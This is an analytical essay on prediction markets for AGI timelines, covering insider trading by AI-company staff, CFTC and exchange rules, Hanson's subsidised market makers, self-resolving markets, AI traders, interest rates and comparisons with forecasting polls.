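Losing some noise traders makes the price accurate sooner, because each remaining order is more likely to come from someone who knows the outcome. But the noise traders who stay lose more on every trade, which gives them a reason to leave too. Once they have all left, the market closes and its price no longer provides any information. The market closes sooner if noise traders refuse to trade at bad prices, as Glosten and Milgrom showed.

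Insiders can also drive away outside researchers. In the earlier example where half the customers had independent signals, a researcher with a favourable signal could pay 34.4 cents for a share she valued at 39.1 cents, which left nearly 5 cents to cover her costs. If insiders who know the outcome replace a fifth of the noise traders, the ask rises to 39.1 cents, her profit disappears, and she stops doing research.

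If the insiders really know the outcome, the price still reaches the truth sooner than before. If the market maker wrongly suspects that they do, she sets the same wide spread, the researchers leave, and nobody replaces their evidence. A contract on next week's launch is closer to the first case, while a contract on AGI before 2030 is closer to the second because staff know little about such distant dates.

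Data on real markets suggest that insiders take only a small share of the money. Macey and Enriques report that Gómez-Cram and colleagues, using a strict test, found likely insider trading in 967 of Polymarket's 1.72 million accounts. These accounts made 0.2% of trades by value and 1.3% of profits, and traded in only 6% of markets. The test probably misses many people who had one secret and bet on it once.

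Other traders' losses to suspicious accounts also seem concentrated. The bets that Mitts and Ofir flagged won 75.0% of the time, close to the 74.4% their prices implied. But the bets with the highest suspicion scores made $171.8 million more than prices implied, while the remaining flagged bets made $52.8 million less. An average over the whole exchange may therefore be a poor guide to a market that insiders have chosen to trade in.

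There is no sign that ordinary traders are leaving prediction markets in large numbers. Prediction-market trading on exchanges registered with the CFTC exceeded $25 billion in 2025, and these exchanges listed more than 8,000 contracts in May 2026 alone, compared with about 220 in all of 2021. Stock markets also still have plenty of ordinary investors, even though insiders appear to trade ahead of about one in five company mergers. But participation in both kinds of market might have been higher without insiders, and most of the growth in prediction markets came from sport.

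AGI contracts have far fewer noise traders to lose. One employee with $5,000 would have brought as much money to Polymarket's AGI contract as 32 of its average traders. Macey and Enriques think bettors who leave lose some entertainment, and they expect exchanges to act if too many leave. But they also say these bettors' losses pay for accurate prices. In a market this small, the forecast could become much less accurate before the exchange lost enough fees to notice.

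### What federal law forbids

The CFTC's main anti-fraud provision, Rule 180.1, covers event contracts as well as other derivatives. Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026) explains that trading with valuable non-public information is not illegal in itself. To violate the rule, the trader must have obtained or used confidential information deceptively, in breach of an existing duty of trust and confidence to its source. When the CFTC adopted the rule in 2011, it expressly declined to require that traders have equal information.

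In the best-known case, federal prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant, in April 2026 with placing Polymarket bets on Nicolás Maduro's capture using classified information about the operation. The CFTC also brought a civil case, alleging that he owed duties of confidentiality to the government and the American people and made more than $400,000. Macey and Enriques describe the prosecution as the first in the United States for insider trading in a prediction market. At the end of October, Legal 500 still described the claims as allegations.

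Gabriel Perez's case is closer to that of an employee who has seen a draft press release. Perez operated the White House teleprompter, so he could read President Trump's speeches in advance, and he bet on Kalshi on which words Trump would use. The CFTC found that he had breached his duty of trust and made $107,539. He agreed to give up the profits, pay a further $65,000 and stay out of these markets for three years.

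George Santos, a former congressman, settled a manipulation case after he traded on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address while posting misleading statements about his plans. The case was about the false impression he created, since he had not stolen anyone's secret. An AI executive who publicly hinted at an announcement in order to raise the price of her shares could face a similar charge.

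Prosecutors can also use the general fraud statutes, but courts have narrowed what those statutes cover. Macey and Enriques cite a 2025 appeal ruling that confidential business information counts as property under them only if it has commercial value to the company. A launch date probably has such value, but an internal estimate that AGI is still ten years away might not. An employee who traded on that estimate could still breach Rule 180.1.

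### Stricter rules from exchanges and employers

Kalshi goes further than federal law. According to Legal 500, it bars people from trading on an event if they have access to important non-public information about it, are in a position to get such information, or can influence the outcome. *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Polymarket published rules in March 2026 against trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and against betting by people who can affect the result. According to Macey and Enriques, both exchanges now also bar people from trading contracts tied to their employers.

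The table applies these rules to people at AI companies. Its answers are likely interpretations, since no court appears to have ruled on such a case.

| Trader and bet | CFTC Rule 180.1 | Kalshi's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer bets on her company's launch date, which she learned in confidence | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Engineer makes the same bet with her employer's permission | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
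| Researcher bets on a rival's announcement, using only published papers | Allowed | Allowed, unless she can get non-public facts about it |
| Executive bets on an announcement she will decide | Depends on her duties and on any deception | Forbidden |

Under Kalshi's rule, most OpenAI staff are probably barred from trading the contract on whether OpenAI will achieve AGI, even if they have never seen a confidential document. Staff at other AI companies may also be barred from the contract on whether any company will achieve AGI. Kalshi's prices for 2030 are therefore supposed to form without trades from many of the people who might have private evidence about AGI.

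A company's own policy can also affect whether a trade is legal, because a promise of confidentiality can create the duty that a trader breaches. OpenAI has already dismissed an employee over prediction-market trades, and Macey and Enriques point to many new restrictions from private employers. If a company allowed some trading, a bet that would otherwise be fraud could be lawful.

Offshore trading makes these rules harder to enforce. Roberts reported in April that Polymarket's main platform was still outside American law. American authorities nevertheless charged Van Dyke and the Google engineer Michele Spagnuolo over trades there, but they first had to work out who owned the accounts.

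### The new reporting rule and other changes

A CFTC rule adopted on 23 November 2026 should make insiders easier to identify on American exchanges. The proposed version would have required exchanges to collect information from every customer, including name, address, occupation and employer, and keep it for at least five years after a contract ended (Seward & Kissel, *CFTC publishes notice of proposed rulemaking for prediction markets*). The final rule also requires information that identifies traders, and a separate CFTC guidebook covers the details (National Law Review, *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026).

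The rule takes effect in stages. Lowenstein Sandler's *FinTech Five* (2026) gives 29 January 2027 as the date for most requirements and 26 July for reports on large traders. Exchanges have until 30 November 2027 to begin collecting information that identifies traders. By then, Kalshi's contract on AGI arriving before 2027 will have expired, and its contract on AGI arriving before 2028 will have a month left.

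If an exchange recorded each trader's employer, it could check whether anyone at OpenAI had bet on OpenAI. It would still miss an employee who lied about her job or asked a friend to trade for her. Accurate records could also discourage lawful traders who fear that their employer will find out, such as a researcher who bets on a rival company.

The CFTC's other measures were at different stages in early December:

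| Measure | Status | Relevance to AI insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on which event contracts exchanges may list | Approved on 4 December | Could affect contracts that a few people control |
| Customer protection and marketing | Proposed on 3 December, with 60 days for comment | Little direct effect |
| Definition of sports contracts as swaps, a type of derivative | Proposed; 43 state attorneys general oppose it | Part of a dispute over the CFTC's authority |

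The CFTC (2026) proposed the listing rule in June, after withdrawing a 2024 proposal. Macey and Enriques report that the June version counted misuse of non-public information as a reason to prohibit a contract, and distinguished outcomes that individuals can influence from broader ones. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reported that the rule had been approved, but that the announcement gave no details of its provisions.

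Even if the final rule kept both points, it may not apply to contracts on AGI, because the law behind it lets the CFTC prohibit contracts involving certain activities, such as terrorism, war and gaming. An OpenAI announcement does not obviously involve any of them. Under a separate requirement, exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, whatever their subject.

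The customer-protection proposal deals mainly with misleading advertising, hidden payments to promoters and the safety of customers' money, according to The Block's *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules* (2026). The CFTC's dispute with the states could matter more. The states argue that sports bets are outside the agency's jurisdiction, and that it lacks a quorum because it has only one commissioner. If courts accepted the quorum argument, rules unrelated to sport could also be at risk.

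### Trading with permission, delay or disclosure

An AI company owns most of the confidential information its staff would trade on, so it could decide which bets they may make. It might ban bets on its own launches but allow them on AGI contracts with more than a year left. Staff who kept to the permitted bets would breach no duty, although Kalshi would have to change its rule before they could trade there.

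The company would also gain some control over the price. A company that was raising money might welcome employees who bought Yes and find reasons to discipline those who bought No. Employees would need permission to buy either side of a contract, and the people who decide on announcements would still have to stay out of the market.

Requiring a delay on employees' trades could protect short-lived secrets without excluding longer-term knowledge. Suppose an exchange accepted an employee's order but carried it out 90 days later, at the price on that day. The employee could not profit from knowing next week's launch date, but evidence about a chip order for 2028, or about whether a training method is likely to work, would keep most of its value. If the yearly chance of an announcement is 13%, the chance of it coming during the wait is only about 3%.

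Disclosure would make each trade more informative. In the earlier example of Kyle's model, the insider's purchase moved the price, on average, only halfway to the $60 he knew the asset was worth. If the exchange then published his purchase, other traders could work out what he knew and would move the price to $60. But with several rounds of trading, he would have a reason to disguise his information with some misleading trades.

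Other traders might also read too much into a disclosed bet. If an OpenAI researcher bought Yes, they could take it as evidence of a secret breakthrough when she is just more optimistic than her colleagues. Reporting only the combined position of many employees would reduce this risk and protect their privacy. It would also encourage people with unwelcome evidence to trade, since managers could not see who had bet against the company's plans.

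### Markets inside companies

An AI company could instead run a market for its own staff and publish the prices. No outside bettor would lose money to an insider, and the company could delay publishing anything that would help a rival. If three companies were pursuing AGI by different methods and each published a price on whether its method would work, outsiders could combine the prices without any employee trading in public.

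The company would have to pay for the information by funding prizes or a market maker that expected to lose money. Otherwise, with few noise traders to profit from, staff would have little to gain from trading with each other. The company would also have to persuade staff that betting against a project would not harm their careers.

Optimism could also be a problem. On Manifold, prices overstated people's chances of meeting their own goals, and trades by the markets' creators did much to correct them. Staff may know enough to make the same correction, or they may share the company's optimism. Comparing prices on internal deadlines with the results over a few years would show which, because such deadlines pass often enough to build a record.

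Published prices would be most trustworthy if the company could not choose when to release them. An outside body could run the market and publish every price after a fixed delay, perhaps three months, even if it embarrassed the company. Until then, the price would itself be inside information, and an employee who used it to bet on Kalshi would raise the same problems.

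## What could make up for the missing knowledge?

Because current rules keep most insiders out, AGI contracts depend on outsiders, who have little evidence and little reason to look for more. Proposed remedies include subsidies and AI traders, and some would abandon these markets altogether. The value of each depends on whether anyone gains new information. More trading alone does little for accuracy, since a thousand traders who have all read the same chart add no more information than one of them.

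### Paying traders to be right

Researchers on an ordinary exchange earn their money from noise traders, and AGI contracts have few of those. A sponsor who wants a forecast can take the noise traders' place and lose money on purpose. Robin Hanson found a way to cap the loss. His *Combinatorial Information Market Design* proposed an automated market maker that would work even with very few traders, and his *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) set out what it costs.

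Under his rule, anyone can replace the current forecast with her own. Once the outcome is known, she receives a score for her forecast's accuracy and pays the score owed to the person before her. The intermediate payments cancel, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last, however many people traded.

Traders don't need to think about scores, because the same rule works as a market in shares. If traders hold y Yes shares and n No shares, the program calculates

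C = b · ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and charges each trader the amount by which her purchase raises C. The sponsor chooses b, which sets how much money it takes to move the price. The price of Yes is e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), which starts at 50 cents when nobody holds any shares.

With b at $10,000 and a starting price of 50 cents, the sponsor can lose at most b · ln 2, or $6,931. It loses that much only if traders become certain of the outcome and are right. Suppose the price has since fallen to 30 cents, and a trader has good evidence that the chance is 50%. She buys 8,473 Yes shares for $3,365, which brings the price to 50 cents. The shares will pay $4,237 on average, so she expects to gain $872.

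If a sponsor covers a market maker's losses, an informed trader can profit without noise traders or anyone who disagrees with her. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, point out that such a market can absorb information from a single trader. It also avoids the no-trade theorem, because the sponsor's losses let traders gain as a group.

The sponsor gets fairly good value. If traders learn nothing and the price ends where it began, the subsidy costs nothing. Hanson shows that a sponsor can keep the expected cost down by starting the price at her own estimate. If that estimate is 14 cents, she expects to lose at most $4,050, although she would lose $19,661 if the event happened and traders had predicted it.

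A deeper market costs more, whatever pricing formula it uses. In this example, moving the price one cent from 50 cents takes about 400 shares. Chen and Pennock's results imply that any market maker of this general type that starts at even odds and provides at least that depth at every price must risk $5,000 or more.

The subsidy's main weakness is that it does not pay the trader for waiting. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, tying up $3,365 would cost her about $420 over three years and $1,616 over ten. She could stop buying shares when the next one is no longer worth the wait, but then the price would not reach her estimate.

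| Time to payout | Gain from moving the price to 50 cents, after lost interest | Price at which she does best to stop | Gain if she stops there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | $872 | 50¢ | $872 |
| 3 years | $452 | 44¢ | $521 |
| 10 years | −$744 | 34¢ | $49 |

A richer sponsor could raise b to $100,000, and every dollar figure in the table would grow tenfold. But the trader would still stop at 34 cents in the ten-year market, because the last share she buys has to make up for ten years of lost interest. To move the price past that, the sponsor would also have to pay interest on positions.

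Hanson's rule also suits AGI dates because a single market can cover several possible years. The maximum loss is b · ln N for N outcomes that start out equally likely, which is $16,094 with separate outcomes for 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030 and "later or never". The prices always add up to a dollar, so the implied probabilities of AGI by each deadline are consistent with each other. Someone who knows about a delayed chip order could bet on 2028, on the condition that AGI has not arrived earlier, without changing the price for 2027. Hanson proved that no other rule of this kind has that property when there are three or more outcomes.

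A subsidy can bring in new information if someone can find it for less than the prize. An $872 prize might pay for a few days' work on benchmark data, but it won't produce evidence about 2030 that nobody can yet obtain.

### Who would pay?

*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* proposes that AI companies, other large technology firms and philanthropic donors fund markets on AI's economic effects. It argues that students choosing a career and governments planning retraining programmes already have to guess which jobs will last, and that few experts have a financial reason to work out detailed answers.

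They suggest contracts on employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes these figures each year for about 830 occupations, and no trader could plausibly change the national total for a large occupation. The contracts would not show how much of a change AI caused, but a student deciding whether to train as a bookkeeper mainly needs to know whether the job will exist.

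The authors prefer sponsorship to providing the trading capital directly, which would leave the sponsor holding unwanted shares. The sponsor would instead deposit money to pay people for standing offers that narrow the spread or add depth. Hanson's rule rewards traders for moving the price towards the truth, whereas these payments reward trading, in the hope that informed traders will follow. The authors don't know how much sponsorship that would take and want to run experiments to find out.

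AI companies would be odd sponsors for contracts on their own progress. Kalshi's rules bar their staff from many of these contracts, so a company would be paying outsiders to guess what its own researchers had already measured. Publishing the measurements would be cheaper and more informative. It would make more sense for the companies to sponsor contracts on jobs and wages, where they have less private information and the evidence is spread across thousands of employers.

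In a comment under the proposal, a reader raises another problem. If a few large sponsors and traders share the same outlook, the market can have a narrow spread and high volume even though the price reflects little more than their agreement.

### Shorter questions

An exchange could ask about next year's benchmark scores, computing power or AI revenue instead of about 2030. Such contracts cost less to hold, and traders soon find out whether they were right, so a good forecaster could build a track record. They also better match what people inside AI companies know, which mostly concerns the next few months.

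How much traders can learn about AGI from a short-term question depends on how strongly the two are linked. Suppose AGI before 2030 has a 50% chance if some model passes a certain test next year, and a 35% chance otherwise. If the price of a contract on passing the test rises from 40 to 90 cents, the implied chance of AGI rises only from 41% to 48.5%. The 50% and 35% are also somebody's judgement, and the short-term contract's outcome doesn't show whether they are right.

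ARC-AGI-3, one of the benchmarks the sponsorship proposal suggests, shows how quickly the link between a benchmark score and AGI can weaken. It consists of puzzle environments that people can solve without instructions. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%, so a high score might have looked like a good sign of AGI. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed. The foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI. A contract on the benchmark could have rewarded people who foresaw this jump, but it would not have helped settle the argument about AGI.

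Contracts on computing power, like inside knowledge of chip orders, don't show what the trained models will be able to do. Revenue is a closer measure of transformative AI because it shows that customers are willing to pay. But a company's revenue of $100 billion a year would equal only about a third of one per cent of American output, so even a very high revenue forecast could come true without the economy being transformed.

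Contracts on revenue also may not meet one of the proposal's own requirements, that somebody keep publishing the figure in the same form, because a private company can stop disclosing its revenue or change what it counts. Official employment figures are much safer in this respect, but they come out late and, as the proposal acknowledges, contracts on unemployment have so far attracted little interest.

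The proposal's most useful idea may be to compare short-term contracts of different types. If traders expect rapid progress on benchmarks but little change in employment, the difference shows how slowly they think firms will adopt AI. An AGI contract can't separate these two beliefs. Two or three years of such prices, checked against results, would provide new information about how capability leads to economic change, though the date of transformative AI would still be a matter of judgement.

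### Markets that forecast other markets

Traders might not have to wait for AGI if each contract paid out the price of the next. A contract ending in December 2027 would pay the 2028 contract's price at that time, the 2028 contract would pay the price of the 2029 one, and so on until the last, which would pay on the event itself. Traders would get their money back every year and before AGI could change what a dollar is worth to them, which a contract on the event itself can't guarantee.

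But traders would profit from predicting each other. Suppose the true chance is 40%, and every contract in the chain trades at 60 cents. A trader who knows this can buy No for 40 cents. If the next contract still trades at 60 cents at the end of the year, she gets her 40 cents back but loses a year's interest. If it has fallen to 40 cents, she gets 60. At an interest rate of 4%, she needs at least an 8% chance that other traders will have corrected the price by then to break even. The other traders face the same choice, so they may all wait for someone else to go first.

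In the last year of the chain, the event is close enough for traders to profit from being right about it. If traders one year earlier trust that those prices will be accurate, they have a reason to correct their own, and the same reasoning can apply to each earlier year, back to the present. This requires every group of traders to trust the next, perhaps over ten years.

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed a more careful version that never checks the outcome. People forecast in turn, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a small, fixed chance of ending. It then pays most people according to how much closer their forecast was to the final one than the previous forecast was, and gives the last few a flat fee.

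The flat fee is there because people near the end would otherwise have a reason to lie. In the paper's example, Ann privately believes the chance is 49%, but others know she might have seen evidence that would put it at 99%. Ben forecasts next, has almost no evidence of his own, and will believe her. If Ann reports 49%, Ben says about the same and she scores −0.69. If she falsely reports 99%, he again agrees and she scores about −0.06, because this scoring method rewards confident agreement more than uncertain agreement.

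Ann earns the most by reporting honestly if many other people, each with their own evidence, make forecasts between hers and the final one, because their forecasts would outweigh a lie from her. The number needed depends on how good their evidence is. With signals that are right 60% of the time, as in the earlier example, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula implies that every 34 additional forecasters halve the limit on how far one report can distort the final forecast.

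Their proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that everyone starts with the same prior and that, given the outcome, each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's. Both assumptions are doubtful for AGI, because forecasters disagree about fundamentals and read the same charts. If they all share a mistake, the final forecast will contain it, and the market will pay them for making it.

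*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) questions the whole approach, calling such a market a bubble without a fundamental value. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which was right 75% of the time. The organisers paid traders based on the final prices because the replications took too long. The market's accuracy does not support the method, because the traders had expected the real results to decide their winnings.

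One experiment gives some support to the idea that a market can work without a known outcome. In *Self-resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij compared ordinary markets with otherwise identical ones that settled on their own prices, and found their average accuracy practically equivalent. One explanation is that an honest answer to the question is the only target all the traders can expect each other to aim for. For AGI they would have other targets, such as a famous forecast of 2027, and someone who wanted AGI to look close could try to push up the final price, because the real outcome would never settle the bets.

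Chains and self-settling markets might encourage people to reveal what they already know about distant dates, but they don't give anyone a better way to learn more.

### AI systems as traders

An AI forecaster could make it worthwhile to correct small markets if it can read the evidence and place the trade for a few dollars. A human researcher probably has better things to do for an expected profit of $200 from Polymarket's AGI contract, or $49 from the subsidised ten-year market above.

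The Grossman–Stiglitz formula shows how large the effect could be. In the earlier example, where research could remove only a fifth of the uncertainty, the price followed the learnable part of the return very loosely, with an R² of 0.11. If research cost a tenth as much and nothing else changed, R² would rise to 0.92. But the price would still contain no information about the other four fifths of the uncertainty, which no amount of research can remove.

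AI forecasts were already fairly good by late 2025. That October, the best language model on ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute, had an error score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people chosen for their excellent forecasting records. On the institute's trend line, the two scores would be equal around November 2026. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the gap may have closed. But these scores come mostly from questions that resolved within weeks or months, so they are weak evidence of skill at predicting events several years away.

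AI traders would be most useful for work that people find tedious, such as reading contract rules closely or checking hundreds of chip orders and job advertisements for signs of a company's plans. This analysis would produce new information, but it wouldn't give the traders access to unpublished test results. Someone would have to supply those, and that person would be the insider.

Many AI traders could also provide little more information than one. Copies of the same model, given the same documents, will tend to make the same mistakes, and models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. A hundred AI accounts buying Yes could push a price up quickly and give the impression of broad agreement.

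AI traders also don't remove the cost of waiting, because somebody has to supply their money. They could make research cheap enough for the $49 to be worth collecting, but the price in that ten-year market would still stop at 34 cents.

### What interest rates imply

The bond market is much larger than any prediction market, and it may already contain a forecast of transformative AI. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish make this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2023). If people expected to be much richer in ten years, they would want to spend some of that wealth now, so they would save less and borrow more. They would do the same if they expected AI to kill them, so either expectation would raise interest rates.

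A standard formula expresses the first half of the argument:

r = ρ + γg.

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and expected growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30%, the rate would be 31%.

Most people who take transformative AI seriously are unsure whether it will come, which makes the effect smaller. Suppose a ten-year bond would yield 3% after inflation in an ordinary future. Suppose also that there is some chance its owner will be extremely rich or dead by the time it pays out, so that a dollar will be almost worthless to her.

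| Chance that the payment is almost worthless | Ten-year yield after inflation |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.1% |
| 30% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 10.4% |

The ten-year US yield of 5.06% in December 2026 is about 2.5% after inflation, if investors expect prices to rise by 2.5% a year. Combined with the two-year yield of 4.85%, it implies a rate before inflation of roughly 5.1% a year from the third year to the tenth. Investors do not appear to expect explosive economic growth in the early 2030s.

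This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Kalshi's ladder, which gives a 44% chance that OpenAI announces AGI before 2030. If that were also the chance that dollars will hardly matter by 2036, the ten-year yield after inflation should be around 9%. The simplest explanation is that traders expect OpenAI to announce AGI well before the economy changes, or without the economy changing much at all. Interest rates therefore help forecast economic change, which the AGI contracts don't cover.

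Interest rates are an imprecise measure of expectations about AI, though. A 10% chance of transformation adds about one percentage point to long-term rates, and government deficits, inflation or a change in central bank policy can easily move them by as much. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Someone who expects AI to take her job may save more because she will need the money more, and if enough people did so, interest rates would fall.

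Critics of the argument also doubt that bond traders have thought about transformative AI. If hardly any of them have a probability for AGI in mind, bond prices can't reflect one. In mid-February 2020, share prices were still close to record highs even though the evidence of a coming pandemic was already public and pandemics were a far more familiar danger than AI.

Chow and his co-authors would answer that anyone who knows better can profit by borrowing at today's low rates or betting that rates will rise. But a bet on rising rates pays only if other investors change their minds while money still matters, so the bettor has to forecast their opinions as well as AI. Borrowing to spend more now doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion, but few people can borrow enough to affect a market worth tens of trillions of dollars. Low rates are decent evidence that wealthy investors as a group don't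 expect transformative AI soon, but much weaker evidence that these investors have looked into the question and know something others don't.

### Polls and expert panels

People in a forecasting poll don't have to tie up money until the outcome is known, and they can explain their reasons, which a market price doesn't show. Markets might still be worth using if they were clearly more accurate. The best evidence on this comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015.

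*Crowd Prediction Systems* compares polls with play-money markets that used Hanson's rule. In the polls, teams shared information and a formula combined their forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records. The table gives the average error on 136 questions, measured by the Brier score, which here adds up the errors for all possible answers and so runs from 0 to 2.

| Forecasters | Market | Team poll |
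|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants (404 in the market, 430 in the poll) | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Top performers from earlier years (122 and 139) | 0.173 | 0.156 |

The organisers randomly assigned ordinary participants to a system, except for some who kept their random assignment from the year before. The top performers partly chose their own. The poll's lead isn't large enough in either row to rule out chance. The evidence for the gap between the rows is much stronger. Groups of top performers made about a fifth less error than ordinary groups three times their size, whichever system they used, so who took part mattered more than whether they traded or answered a poll.

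The type of market mattered too. In the experiment mentioned earlier, the automated market maker, which used Hanson's rule, had an average error of 0.211, against 0.245 for the order book. The order book did worst early in a question's life and on questions with few traders, and AGI contracts face both conditions. An earlier study from the same tournament found that team polls beat order-book markets when the answer was months away and roughly tied with them in the final weeks.

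Markets and polls were about equally good at finding the best forecasters. People who had reached the top group through markets later did as well in team polls as those who had reached it through polls. Among ordinary participants, rankings were more stable from year to year in polls (a correlation of 0.38) than in markets (0.20), where a single large bet could decide someone's position. The markets used play money and the questions typically lasted 82 days, so these results don't show that polls would beat a well-funded market, or that anyone can forecast AI ten years ahead.

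Prizes can give polls some of a market's incentives. A Metaculus employee, replying to the sponsorship proposal, pointed to a Metaculus tournament on AI and jobs with $35,000 in prizes, including $30,000 for accuracy. That amount would cover the worst-case losses of five subsidised markets like the one described above. Unlike traders in those markets, tournament participants don't have to lock up savings until the answer is known.

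On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a date of 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. The dates for these two definitions are about four years apart, though much the same community answered both questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is far more cautious. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, slightly below the chance Kalshi's traders gave an OpenAI announcement before 2030.

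Much of that twenty-year difference must come from the panel's demanding definition, but the experts' dates may also be too late. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Both sets of forecasts predate GPT-6 Astra. A panel's organizers can at least ask the same people the same question again after a release like that, and ask those who changed their minds which evidence persuaded them.
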